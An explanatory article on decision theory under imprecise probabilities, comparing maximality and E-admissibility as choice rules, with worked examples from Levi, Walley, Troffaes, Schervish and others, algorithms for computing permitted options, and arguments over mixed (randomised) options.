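# Maximality and E-admissibility: two rules for choosing when no option is best

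## When an agent has no best option

The standard advice in decision theory is to choose the option with the highest expected utility. An agent can follow this advice only if one probability function captures its beliefs and one utility function captures its values. If its beliefs or values are less settled, there may be no option that is at least as good as all the others, but the agent must still choose. Maximality and E-admissibility are two rules for such choices. Maximality permits any option that no single alternative beats. E-admissibility permits an option only if it would be best under at least one of the probability or utility functions that the agent has not ruled out.

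### Expected utility

In an example from Huntley and Troffaes (2011), *Normal Form Backward Induction for Decision Trees with Coherent Lower Previsions*, a walker in the Lake District has to decide whether to carry a waterproof. Each option is a function from states of the world (rain or dry) to utilities, which measure how much the walker values each result. The menu is the set of options available at one choice, here two. An option's expected utility is the sum of its utilities in each state, each multiplied by the probability of that state.

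| Option | Utility if rain | Utility if dry | Expected utility, chance of rain 0.2 | Chance 0.5 | Chance 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the waterproof | 10 | 15 | 14 | 12.5 | 11.5 |
| Leave it behind | 5 | 20 | 17 | 12.5 | 9.5 |

The walker should take the waterproof if the chance of rain is 0.7 and leave it if the chance is 0.2. At 0.5 the options tie, so the walker may choose either.

Utilities come from preferences between lotteries. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), someone choosing a holiday likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok's utility is the chance of Cardiff that would make a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam as attractive as Bangkok. If that chance is 3/4, Bangkok's utility is 3/4. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as on a thermometer, but the relative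 sizes of the gaps between utilities are not. A mixture of options is a lottery that yields one of them with stated chances.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that if an agent's preferences over lotteries meet a few conditions, the agent can be treated as maximizing expected utility. The two conditions that matter here are Ordering and Independence. Ordering requires preferences to be complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent considers at least one to be as good as the other. They are transitive if, whenever the agent considers A at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, the agent also considers A at least as good as C. Independence requires that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them unchanged. For example, someone who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok should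 also prefer a coin toss between Cardiff and staying at home to a coin toss between Bangkok and staying at home. Expected utility satisfies Independence because the shared option adds the same amount to the expected utility of each mixture.

### Beliefs too vague for one probability function

A weather forecast may give the walker a usable number, but other questions are harder to put a number on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) asks how confident one should be that the world will be over four degrees hotter on average by 2080. If 0.75 seems about right, it is hard to say why 0.7497 would be wrong. It is equally hard to say whether that much warming is more likely than getting at least one head in two tosses of a fair coin, which has a probability of exactly 0.75.

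The economist John Maynard Keynes held in 1921 that some pairs of probabilities cannot be compared. The statistician I. J. Good thought that most subjective probabilities belong only to an interval of values. On the usual reading of Good, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* relates, the agent has a precise probability function in a mental "black box" but only indirect access to it. The philosopher Isaac Levi held instead that an agent may know its own mind and still decline to settle on a number, because any particular number would be arbitrary on its evidence. Declining is then a considered judgement, much like suspending judgement between two rival theories.

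Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, calls an agent's probabilities "imprecise" when the agent is committed to one probability function but cannot identify it, and "indeterminate" when the agent recognizes several functions as permissible. The distinction matters for choice because the first agent has a best option but may not know which it is, while the second may not have one.

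A credal set is the set of probability functions that an agent has not ruled out, and the whole set represents the agent's state of belief. Levi also requires the set to be convex, meaning that if it contains two functions, it contains every weighted average of them. The argument is that an average is a possible way to resolve the conflict between the two, and an agent that is suspending judgement should not exclude possible resolutions in advance. This argument is weaker than it looks, because an average can lose a property that both functions share. Suppose both functions treat two coin tosses as independent, but one gives heads a probability of 0.9 on each toss and the other gives 0.1. Their equal-weight average gives two heads a probability of 0.41, whereas independence would require 0.25.

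If the walker's credal set contains a probability function for every chance of rain from 0.2 to 0.7, taking the waterproof is better under some of these functions and leaving it is better under others, so neither option is at least as good as the other under all of them.

### Values too unsettled for one utility function

An agent can also know exactly what will happen and still be unable to rank the outcomes. Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, imagines a man named Ashraf who can stop only one of two terrorist attacks. One would destroy the historic city of Nineveh without killing anyone, and the other would kill a thousand people elsewhere. After reasoning as far as he can, Ashraf concludes that neither outcome is at least as good as the other. He still has many firm preferences. For example, he would let Nineveh be destroyed to save the whole of Syria.

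A utility set, the set of utility functions an agent has not ruled out, can represent a position like this. Some functions in Ashraf's set would rank the thousand lives above Nineveh and others would do the reverse, but all of them would rank destroying Syria as worse than destroying Nineveh. When beliefs and values are both unsettled, Levi pairs every permissible probability function with every permissible utility function and calculates the options' expected utilities for each pair.

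Sen distinguishes this problem from "non-commensurability", the lack of a common unit. Someone who loves bananas and hates apples can easily choose between them even without a common unit. Ashraf, however, still can't rank the two outcomes after doing his best to value them.

### Optimal and maximal

An option is optimal if it is at least as good as every other option on the menu, and maximal if no other option is better. Every optimal option is maximal, and when preferences are complete, every maximal option is also optimal. For the walker with the wide credal set, both options are maximal but neither is optimal.

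Sen's case for acting on a maximal option starts from the claim that a ranking can still be incomplete when the reasoning behind it is finished. Ashraf can answer every comparison put to him. In his ranking, "Saving Nineveh is at least as good as saving the thousand" is false, and so is the reverse. Anyone who insists that one of the two must be true needs to give a reason. That a complete ranking would make decisions easier is not enough, because the dispute is about whether decisions need one.

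Sen calls this kind of incompleteness assertive. Incompleteness can also be tentative, when more information or thought would settle the ranking but the agent must choose now. Advising the agent to find out more then evades the question of what to choose. Buridan's ass, the donkey that starved between two haystacks, is usually assumed to have been indifferent between them, but Sen prefers to suppose that one was better and the ass could not work out which. Either haystack was better than starving, so starvation was the only option that was not maximal. The ass starved because it would not choose a haystack without knowing which was best.

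Sen's argument from Buridan's ass seems right as a case against insisting on optimality, but it does little to help us choose between maximality and E-admissibility. Each haystack would be best under some way of resolving the donkey's doubt, and starving would be best under none, so both rules let the donkey eat from either stack and forbid it to starve. Sen adds that reasoning alone cannot determine which maximal option to pick. Levi disagrees, and thinks the agent's probabilities and utilities can exclude some options that no single rival beats.

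### Incomparability and indifference

An agent that prefers neither of two options may be indifferent, having judged them equally good, or it may find them incomparable, having reached no such judgement. Economists who identify preference with choice have little use for this distinction. An agent facing two options must take one, and they count the one it takes as at least weakly preferred, so its preferences are automatically complete. Most philosophers treat preference as a judgement that explains choice, which allows for an agent that chooses without having made that judgement.

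The usual test of whether two options are equally good is to improve one of them slightly. In Ruth Chang's version, someone is choosing between a career as a corporate lawyer and one as a philosopher, with the details filled in so that neither is better. If the two careers were equally good, adding $1,000 to the lawyer's salary would make the legal career better than the philosophical one. Many people find that it does not, and conclude that the careers were never equal. Ronald de Sousa gave the argument in 1974, and the device of improving one of two apparently tied options goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954).

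The walker example shows this numerically. Suppose a chocolate bar in the pocket of the waterproof adds 1 to its utility whether or not it rains. For a walker who is sure that the chance of rain is 0.5, the bar breaks the tie in favour of taking the waterproof, 13.5 to 12.5. For the walker whose credal set runs from 0.2 to 0.7, the bar does not settle the choice, because at 0.2 taking the waterproof has an expected utility of 15 and leaving it behind has 17. The sweetening would have to exceed 3 for taking the waterproof to have the higher expected utility under every probability function in the set.

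Raleigh (2023), in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, objects that the argument can be run in reverse. Someone who starts by assuming completeness can conclude from the same judgements about the two careers that the careers are equally good and that transitivity fails. One therefore needs a separate reason to keep transitivity and give up completeness. Raleigh is correct about the logic. But an agent with a credal set has such a reason if it counts one option as at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set. That relation is transitive because it is transitive for each function, and it is incomplete whenever the functions disagree. This reply to Raleigh depends on the case for having a credal set.

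Donald Regan proposed in 1989 that a fully rational person in Chang's example should say only that she is uncertain which career is better. A strict Bayesian would say something similar about imprecise probabilities, and Levi's reply applies here too. Although some agents are unsure what their own ranking is, others are quite sure that they have none.

### Giving up Ordering or giving up Independence

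Agents with unsettled beliefs must give up some part of the standard theory, and a well-known problem from Daniel Ellsberg shows which parts they might give up. An urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, yet would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow", though some experiments suggest that this pattern is rarer than its fame implies. No single probability function fits both preferences, since the first requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires the opposite. The second pair of bets is the first pair with a prize for yellow added to each bet, so the reversal also violates Independence, in the form Savage called the sure-thing principle.

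The familiar response, as Seidenfeld (1988) notes in *Decision Theory Without "Independence" or Without "Ordering"*, is to relax Independence. Γ-maximin does this by choosing the option whose lowest expected utility across the credal set is highest. If the chance of blue is anywhere from 0 to 2/3, a one-unit bet on red is worth 1/3 and a bet on blue might be worth nothing, so the rule ranks red above blue. A bet on "blue or yellow" is worth 2/3 and a bet on "red or yellow" might be worth only 1/3, so the rule ranks "blue or yellow" higher. Because every option gets a single score, the rule preserves Ordering.

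The other response is to give up completeness, and so Ordering too. The bets in each pair are then incomparable, because the ambiguous bet might be worth more or less than the other. An agent may choose as Ellsberg's subjects do without preferring red to blue, so it has no pair of preferences that violates Independence. It may equally well choose the other way. Maximality and E-admissibility both take this approach.

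### Where the two rules came from

A choice rule takes a menu and returns the options the agent may choose, always at least one. Huntley and Troffaes trace maximality to the Marquis de Condorcet, the eighteenth-century French mathematician who studied voting, and then to Sen and Peter Walley. According to Levi, the word "maximal" in this sense comes from Sen's 1970 work on social choice. Walley made the rule a standard part of the theory of imprecise probability in a 1991 book.

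Levi formulated E-admissibility, where the E stands for "expectation", in a 1974 article and again in *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980). Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2003), in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, find a precursor in Savage's 1954 book, in a discussion of how a group whose members hold different probabilities should decide together. In 1980 Levi still allowed maximality in certain special cases, but he withdrew this exception after criticism from Teddy Seidenfeld.

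Both rules reduce to maximizing expected utility when there is a single probability function and a single utility function. Both forbid an option if some alternative has higher expected utility under every function in the set. Schervish and colleagues also prove that, under either rule, no finite collection of bets can guarantee a loss if the rule requires the agent to take each bet over not betting.

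That guarantee does not cover trades that a rule merely permits. The walker may trade the waterproof and chocolate bar for going without, since neither option beats the other, and may later trade going without for a waterproof alone. Both rules permit each trade, yet the walker has lost a chocolate bar for nothing. So the dispute over how to choose without a best option concerns both which options an agent may take from a single menu and whether it can keep choosing that way without being led to something worse than it could have kept.

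## What each rule permits

Maximality and E-admissibility differ over whether one probability function has to serve for every comparison between an option and its rivals. Let EU(P, f) stand for the expected utility of option f under probability function P. The definitions that De Bock (2020), in *Archimedean Choice Functions*, gives come to this:

- f is maximal if, for every rival g on the menu, there is a P in the credal set such that EU(P, f) ≥ EU(P, g).
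- f is E-admissible if there is a P in the credal set such that, for every rival g on the menu, EU(P, f) ≥ EU(P, g).

Both rules use the same inequality but order the quantifiers differently. Maximality begins (∀g)(∃P), "for every rival g there is a probability function P", and E-admissibility begins (∃P)(∀g). To defend a maximal option, the agent may therefore cite different probability functions against different rivals, whereas an E-admissible option needs a single function that works against all of them.

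If the agent's values are unsettled too, P stands for one of Levi's probability-utility pairs, and the definitions otherwise stay as they are.

Saying that a rule permits an option can mean that the agent is free to take it, or only that the agent lacks grounds for rejecting it. De Bock intends the second, weaker reading, on which a rule permits several options when the available information is not enough to decide between them. The mathematics is the same on both readings.

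### An option that is never best

Schervish and colleagues illustrate the difference with three options. Option f pays 1 if an event E happens and 0 otherwise, g pays 1 if E does not happen and 0 otherwise, and h pays 0.4 either way. The credal set contains every probability function that gives E a probability from 0.25 to 0.75, inclusive.

| Option | Expected utility, P(E) = 0.25 | P(E) = 0.4 | P(E) = 0.5 | P(E) = 0.6 | P(E) = 0.75 |
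|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| g | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| h | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Option h has at least as much expected utility as f when P(E) is 0.4 or less, and at least as much as g when P(E) is 0.6 or more. Neither rival therefore beats h under every probability the agent considers, so h is maximal. But h is not E-admissible, because no value of P(E) is both at most 0.4 and at least 0.6. Either f or g has an expected utility of at least 0.5 at every value of P(E).

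Both rules permit f, which is best when P(E) is 0.75, and g, which is best when P(E) is 0.25. Γ-maximin permits only h, because h's lowest expected utility is 0.4, while the lowest for both f and g is 0.25.

The two rules disagree about h when its sure payment is at least 0.25 but less than 0.5. If h paid less than 0.25, f would beat it under every function, and both rules would forbid it. If h paid between 0.5 and 0.75, it would be best under some functions, and both rules would permit all three options. If h paid more than 0.75, it would be the only option permitted by either rule.

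At exactly 0.25, h ties with f under one function and does worse than f under all the others. But h is still maximal, because a rival eliminates an option only by doing better under every function.

### Where the rules agree

Every E-admissible option is maximal. Suppose f has the highest expected utility on the menu under some function P. Then f does at least as well as every rival under P. Maximality requires only that f do at least as well as each rival under some function, which may differ from rival to rival, so using P for all of them is enough.

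When a menu has two options, the rules always permit the same options. Each option has only one rival, so a function that works against that rival works against all of them. If the agent had to choose between f and h, or between g and h, both rules would permit both options.

Another way to find the E-admissible options is to take each function in the credal set, list the options that maximize expected utility under it, and pool the lists. *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices* (Decadt, Erreygers and colleagues, 2022) defines the rule this way. In a finite menu, at least one option maximizes expected utility under any given function, so there is always at least one E-admissible option, and therefore at least one maximal option.

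### Three other rules

Γ-maximin ranks options by their lowest expected utility, and Γ-maximax ranks them by their highest. Interval dominance forbids an option if its highest expected utility is below the lowest of some other option.

In the theory of imprecise probability, an option's lowest expected utility is the most the agent would pay for it, and its highest expected utility is the least the agent would sell it for. *Nonlinear desirability theory* (2022) notes that, on this reading, interval dominance forbids an option when there is a price at which the agent would both sell that option and buy some rival.

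Troffaes (2007), in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities*, uses a single example to show that all five rules can permit different sets of options. In the example, a coin has a chance of heads between 0.28 and 0.7, and the agent chooses among six options.

| Option | Heads | Tails | Lowest expected utility | Highest expected utility | Rules that permit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
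| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | 2.80 | E-admissibility, maximality, interval dominance |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 | 2.88 | Γ-maximax, E-admissibility, maximality, interval dominance |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.70 | E-admissibility, maximality, interval dominance |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 | 2.30 | None |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | Γ-maximin, maximality, interval dominance |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 | 2.78 | Interval dominance |

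Option 2 is best when the chance of heads is below 0.4, option 3 when it is between 0.4 and 2/3, and option 1 when it is above 2/3. Option 5 corresponds to h because it beats each rival somewhere in the range but is never best.

Option 4 fails every test because its expected utility never exceeds 2.30 and option 5 guarantees 2.35. The agent would sell option 4 for 2.32 and buy option 5 at the same price.

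Interval dominance is a weak test, as option 6 shows. Option 1 has a higher expected utility than option 6 at every chance of heads from 0.28 to 0.7, by at least 0.02. Interval dominance still permits option 6, because its highest expected utility, 2.78, is well above every rival's lowest. The rule compares one option's expected utility under one function with another's under a different function, and Denœux (2019) argues in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* that it therefore permits too many options.

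The pattern in the table holds for every menu, provided that the credal set is closed, meaning that it includes its own boundary. Troffaes proves that every Γ-maximax option is E-admissible, that every E-admissible option is maximal, and that every maximal option survives interval dominance. Every Γ-maximin option is maximal, but it need not be E-admissible, as h and option 5 show. The proofs are short:

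- If an option is Γ-maximax, take the function under which it reaches its highest expected utility. No rival can do better under that function, because no rival reaches a higher figure under any function. The option is therefore E-admissible.
- If a rival beats an option under every function, the rival's lowest expected utility is also higher than the option's. An option that is not maximal therefore cannot be Γ-maximin.
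- If interval dominance forbids an option, some rival's lowest expected utility exceeds the option's highest. That rival beats the option under every function, so the option is not maximal.

Schervish and colleagues show that Γ-maximin can permit an option that both other rules forbid when the set of probabilities excludes a boundary value. Suppose P(E) may take any value above 0.4, up to 0.75. Option f then has higher expected utility than h under every probability function in the set, but the greatest lower bound on f's expected utility is 0.4, the same as h's. Γ-maximin would therefore treat f and h as tied and permit h.

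Under maximality, E-admissibility and interval dominance, an agent that rules out more probability functions never gains a permitted option, though it may lose some. Γ-maximin and Γ-maximax lack this property. Suppose the agent choosing among f, g and h learns that P(E) is at least 0.45. The lowest expected utility of f rises to 0.45, and Γ-maximin now requires f, which it previously forbade. Γ-maximin tends to select a single option even when the agent knows nothing, so it would still select h if P(E) could be anything from 0 to 1.

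### Levi's security test

When several options are E-admissible, Levi allows the agent to keep only those with the highest security level, which he calls S-admissible. An option's security level can mean its worst possible payoff or its lowest expected utility, and Levi uses the lowest expected utility for illustration.

In his example, gamble G1 pays $55 if hypothesis H1 is true and loses $45 if H2 is true. Gamble G2 does the reverse, and R pays nothing either way. The dollar amounts serve as utilities, and the agent has not ruled out any probability for H1. The expected utilities of G1 and G2 always add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more and R is never best. Only the two gambles are E-admissible. Both have a lowest expected utility of −45, so both pass the security test. R is more secure, with a lowest expected utility of 0, but the security test applies only to E-admissible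 options.

If G2 is not available, both G1 and R are E-admissible and the security test selects R. The same happens with G2 and R. An agent that uses Levi's two tests may therefore have to choose R when only one of the gambles is available, but reject it when both are.

Walley lets the agent apply a security test to the maximal options instead. Since every Γ-maximin option is maximal, this gives the same result as applying Γ-maximin to the whole menu, and in Levi's three-way choice it selects R. Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin reach the same verdict by requiring Γ-maximin from the start, whereas Walley makes the security test optional. *Decision Making with Linear Constraints on Probabilities* (2013) objects that, before security is considered, Levi's procedure can reject an action that seems to be the rational choice, but also grants that Γ-maximin may be too pessimistic.

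Levi denies that his security test is a form of pessimism. The agent applies it only after comparing the options as far as its beliefs allow. Choosing the more secure gamble then reflects a secondary goal, not a judgement that bad outcomes are likely. An agent with different secondary goals could use another test, or none.

### Weakly dominated options

One option weakly dominates another if its payoff is at least as high in every state and higher in at least one. In an investment example from Denœux, the payoffs of five stocks depend on which of three economic scenarios occurs.

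| Stock | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 25 | 23 |
| 2 | 49 | 70 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 96 | 1 |
| 4 | 22 | 76 | 25 |
| 5 | 35 | 20 | 23 |

Both rules can permit a weakly dominated option. Stock 1 weakly dominates stock 5 because it pays more in the first two scenarios and the same in the third, so there seems to be no reason ever to buy stock 5. Suppose, however, that only these two stocks are available and the investor has not ruled out a function that gives scenario 3 a probability of 1. The stocks tie under that function, so stock 5 is both maximal and E-admissible by the definitions above.

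Troffaes avoids this by removing every weakly dominated option before applying any of the rules. Walley excludes these options in his definition of maximality, which counts one option as better than another if it weakly dominates the other or has higher expected utility under every probability function. For finite menus, maximality permits the same options under both methods.

The extra step is often unnecessary. If an option is best under a function that gives every state some positive probability, no other option can weakly dominate it, because a dominating option would have higher expected utility under that function. With f, g and h, every function in the credal set gives both states a probability of at least 0.25, so no option that is best under one of these functions can be weakly dominated.

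### Finding the permitted options

To test for maximality, the agent takes each ordered pair of options and finds the first option's lowest expected advantage over the second across the credal set. If that value is positive, the first option is better under every function in the set, so the agent eliminates the second.

Suppose stock 5 is removed and, as Denœux assumes, the investor gives scenario 1 a probability of at least 0.4 and scenario 3 a probability between 0.1 and 0.4. Stock 2 pays 27 more than stock 4 in scenario 1, 6 less in scenario 2 and 23 less in scenario 3. Its expected advantage is lowest when scenario 1 is as unlikely as possible and scenario 3 as likely as possible, which gives the three scenarios probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. Even then, the advantage is 10.8 − 1.2 − 9.2 = 0.4, so stock 2 eliminates stock 4. The full set of comparisons follows.

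| Lowest expected advantage | Over stock 1 | Over stock 2 | Over stock 3 | Over stock 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock 1 | – | −25.2 | −20.1 | −19.7 |
| Stock 2 | −1.2 | – | 5.1 | 0.4 |
| Stock 3 | −31.9 | −40.6 | – | −20.4 |
| Stock 4 | −13.3 | −22.0 | −0.4 | – |

The two positive entries eliminate stocks 3 and 4, which leaves stocks 1 and 2 as the maximal options. Maximality depends on the minimum difference in expected utility between two stocks, not on their separate ranges. Interval dominance compares the ranges and would not eliminate stock 4, because the expected utility of stock 2 can be as low as 30.2 and that of stock 4 as high as 49.3.

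To test whether an option is E-admissible, the agent looks for a probability function in the credal set under which the option does at least as well as every rival. When linear inequalities define the credal set, as they do here, this means checking whether any set of numbers satisfies a list of linear inequalities, which is a linear feasibility problem. For stock 1, probabilities of 0.6, 0 and 0.4 are a solution, giving it an expected utility of 31.4, compared with 30.2 for stock 2 and less for the others. Stock 2 is best at 0.9, 0 and 0.1, so the two rules agree in this case. For h, the list contains both P(E) ≤ 0.4 and P(E) ≥ 0.6, so there is no solution.

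Utkin and Augustin (2005), in *Powerful algorithms for decision making under partial prior information*, turn each of these problems into a linear program, which standard software can solve. A linear program maximizes a quantity subject to linear inequalities. Here the quantity is z, the sum of the probabilities, which cannot exceed 1. The option is E-admissible exactly when the maximum value of z is 1.

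Checking a menu of n options takes n linear programs for E-admissibility and n² − n minimizations for maximality. With ten options, that is 10 linear programs or 90 minimizations. But the linear programs are larger, because each contains a constraint for every rival option. Denœux considers E-admissibility much harder to compute, partly because he works with belief functions, for which a simple sum gives each lowest expected utility. He suggests finding the maximal options first and testing only those for E-admissibility, since only maximal options can be E-admissible.

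Interval dominance needs only 2n expected utilities, so Troffaes proposes it as a quick first filter for both rules. *Improving and benchmarking of algorithms for decision making with lower previsions* (Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado, 2019) compared three algorithms for finding maximal options on randomly generated problems. But filtering first sped up only one of them, and the paper's new algorithm was the fastest in every scenario without the filter.

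Sometimes an agent knows which options it would reject but has not written down a credal set. Decadt and colleagues work backwards from such rejections to the largest credal set consistent with them, and then apply E-admissibility to new menus. Suppose an agent faced with f, g and a sure payment of 0.6 rejects the sure payment. If it follows E-admissibility, then f or g must beat 0.6 under every function in its credal set, so it must have ruled out every value of P(E) from 0.4 to 0.6. This leaves one range below 0.4 and another above 0.6, so the largest consistent credal set is not convex, although Levi would require it to be. The algorithm handles such gaps by solving a separate feasibility problem for each combination of ways in which the rejected options could have been beaten, and it permits an option if any of these problems has a solution.

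### Between maximality and E-admissibility

Some maximal options come closer than others to being E-admissible. Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018), in *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities*, propose a criterion that takes this into account. As with maximality, the agent may use a different function against each rival, but no two of these functions may be further apart than a limit, ε. The criterion is E-admissibility when ε is 0, because the agent must then use the same function against every rival, and it is maximality when ε is large enough to allow any two functions in the credal set.

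The credal set is like a committee of experts advising a politician. Under E-admissibility, the politician may choose a policy only if at least one expert thinks it the best available. Under maximality, the politician may choose a policy if, for each alternative, at least one expert prefers the policy to that alternative. This can be a different expert for each alternative, even if these experts agree on almost nothing. The limit ε controls how much the experts may disagree.

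A single linear program can check whether an option qualifies if the distance between two probability functions is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities they assign to each state. With only two states, this distance is twice the difference in P(E). In the original three-way choice, h does at least as well as f only if P(E) is at most 0.4, and at least as well as g only if P(E) is at least 0.6. The gap between these probabilities is 0.2, so h qualifies once ε reaches 0.4.

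Jansen and colleagues use the same f, g and h in their example and add a fourth option, k, which pays 0.6 if E happens and 11/35 (about 0.31) if it does not. P(E) lies between 0.3 and 0.8. Options h and k both have a lowest expected utility of 0.4, so Γ-maximin ranks them equally, and neither is E-admissible. But k does at least as well as f when P(E) is up to 0.44, and at least as well as g when P(E) is above about 0.53. These two probabilities are close together, and k qualifies when ε is 0.2, while h does not qualify until ε is 0.6.

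Without k on the menu, h would have qualified at 0.4. Adding k moves h further from E-admissibility because h does as well as k only when P(E) is exactly 0.3. The measure therefore depends on which other options are on the menu. An agent also has to choose a value for ε, which its credal set does not determine.

Jansen and colleagues also measure how widely an E-admissible option is best. In the four-option example, f is best when P(E) is between 0.5 and 0.8, and g when it is between 0.3 and 0.5. An option's "maximal extent" is the most that any one state's probability can differ between two functions under which the option is best, which is 0.3 for f and 0.2 for g. With more than two states, an option may be best in a long, thin region of the credal set, so its maximal extent can be large even though it is best under relatively few functions. A second measure, the "uniform extent", corrects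 for this by finding the largest cube-like region that fits inside the region where the option is best.

Option f does better than g on both measures, and Jansen and colleagues suggest that this could be a reason to prefer f. That would require a further argument that being best across a wider range of functions counts in an option's favour. An agent may keep a function in its credal set only because it has no reason to exclude it, and this does not commit the agent to weighting every part of the set equally.

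## Is a compromise that is never best permissible?

Maximality and E-admissibility disagree only about options that no single rival beats but that are not best under any probability function in the credal set. When P(E) may be anything from 0.25 to 0.75, h, the sure payment of 0.4, is such an option. It is a compromise between f, which pays 1 if E occurs, and g, which pays 1 if E does not occur.

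### The case against h

Suppose the agent chooses between f and g by tossing a fair coin that is independent of E. Whether or not E happens, the agent then has an even chance of receiving 1. The coin toss therefore has an expected utility of 0.5 under every function in the credal set, while h has 0.4. Any mixture that gives f a chance between 0.3 and 0.7 also has a higher expected utility than h under every function in the set.

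The argument against h runs as follows:

1. Under every function in the credal set, the coin toss has a higher expected utility than h.
2. Under any one function, a mixture's expected utility is a weighted average of the expected utilities of the options in it, so it cannot exceed that of the better option.
3. Under every function, therefore, f or g has a higher expected utility than h.
4. An agent should choose an option only if it is best under some function that the agent takes seriously, so it should not choose h.

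Everything before the last line is arithmetic, and the third line holds even without the coin. The coin adds a single rival that beats h under every function. Under maximality, an option is impermissible only if such a rival exists.

Troffaes makes the same point about option 5 in the six-option example, which pays 2.35 whichever way the coin lands. An agent that takes option 2 with a chance of 0.2 and option 3 with a chance of 0.8 can expect 2.4 whether the coin lands heads or tails. Troffaes concludes that perhaps option 5 should not count as optimal. This argument does not work against an E-admissible option, because an option that does at least as well as each rival under some probability function also does at least as well as any weighted average of the rivals under that function.

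The last line of the argument is E-admissibility itself, so it needs separate support. Levi compares choice with belief. Just as a person who has ruled out every possibility in which a claim is true should not believe the claim, an agent that has ruled out every function under which an option is best should not choose the option. This comparison will not persuade someone who doubts that a choice must be best by some standard in the way that a belief must be true.

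Levi's second complaint is that maximality wastes information. In the example with G1, G2 and R, lowering both gambles' payoffs by $10 makes each pay $45 or lose $55. R, which was never best before, becomes best whenever the probability of H1 is between 0.45 and 0.55, so E-admissibility now permits it. Maximality permits all three options in both versions, because it compares options only in pairs and no pair has a clear winner in either.

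### When the coin toss is on the menu

The dispute disappears if the agent can choose any mixture of its options. Walley proved in his 1991 book (Theorem 3.9.5) that when the menu contains every mixture of its options, and the credal set is convex and closed, the maximal options are exactly the E-admissible ones. When the coin toss is on the menu, h is impermissible under maximality too.

Schervish and colleagues prove Theorem 1, a more informative result that also covers menus without mixtures. If an option is not E-admissible and the credal set is convex and closed, then some mixture of the E-admissible options has a higher expected utility than that option under every function in the set. Walley's theorem follows because a menu that contains all mixtures contains the one that beats the option, so the option is not maximal. The theorem also holds for an open credal set if the menu is finite,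 but it can fail for a set that includes only part of its boundary.

The proof is easiest to see on a graph with P(E) along the horizontal axis and expected utility up the vertical axis. Each option is a straight line. Option f rises from 0 to 1, g falls from 1 to 0, and h is flat at 0.4. The higher of f and g at each point traces a V, whose lowest point is at 0.5. The region on and above the V is convex. Between 0.25 and 0.75, the line segment for h lies below the V because h is never best.

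By the separating hyperplane theorem, a straight line fits between two closed convex sets that do not meet, provided that one of them is bounded. (The line becomes a plane with three states and a hyperplane with more.) Here a flat line at 0.45 will do. A line that stays below the V, however far the V's arms are extended, can be no steeper than those arms, so sliding it up until it touches the V's lowest point gives the line of some mixture of f and g. The flat line slides up to 0.5, which is the line of the fair coin toss. The mixture's line is above h's throughout the credal set, so the mixture beats h under every function in the set.

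The coin argument for E-admissibility can fail when the credal set is not convex. Suppose the agent has also ruled out every value of P(E) from 0.4 to 0.6. A sure payment of 0.55 is then never best, because f or g is always worth more than 0.6, so E-admissibility forbids it. But no mixture of f and g beats it under every probability function in the set. Any such mixture has expected utilities at 0.25 and 0.75 that average 0.5, so at least one of them is 0.5 or less. A defender of E-admissibility therefore has to rely on the bare claim that a choice must be best under some function. Levi avoids the problem by requiring convexity, but Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, develop ways of eliciting credal sets that need not be convex or even connected.

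### When it is not

Walley, who defends maximality, thinks it reasonable to assume that mixtures are available, which would remove most of the disagreement. Levi, who defends E-admissibility, thinks that menus containing all mixtures are "the exception rather than the rule". He adds that if every menu contained them, nobody could face a choice between just two options.

Levi seems right on this point, but that creates a difficulty for the mixture argument. Both rules forbid h if the coin toss is an available option, and if it isn't, the argument rests on comparing h with something the agent cannot have.

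An agent may nearly always be able to choose between f and g at random, by tossing a coin or glancing at the second hand of a watch. If f and g are actions, such as two medical treatments, the coin has to land before the agent acts. The agent then holds f or g, either of which might be worth only 0.25. If the coin picks f, and the agent can still swap f for h but can no longer have g, both rules permit the swap.

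Akita and Nakamura (2025), in *Randomization and ambiguity perception*, study agents for whom this timing matters. In their example, someone who knows little about either city can bet that the temperature in Athens is at least 20°C, or make the same bet about Beijing. Tossing a coin to choose between the bets does not protect this person if the coin lands before the state of the world is settled, because they still end up with an uncertain bet and meanwhile have to consider the uncertainty about both cities. A coin that lands afterward does protect them, because it evens out the payoffs across states.

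The difference is large for an agent that values each bet by its lowest expected utility. If the coin lands first, the agent will hold a bet worth 0.25 whichever side comes up, so the toss is worth 0.25 and h is better. If the coin lands last, the toss is worth 0.5. An agent that follows maximality cannot object to the coin on these grounds, because the toss has an expected utility of 0.5 under each function in its credal set, whatever the order of events. Maximality therefore ranks the toss above h.

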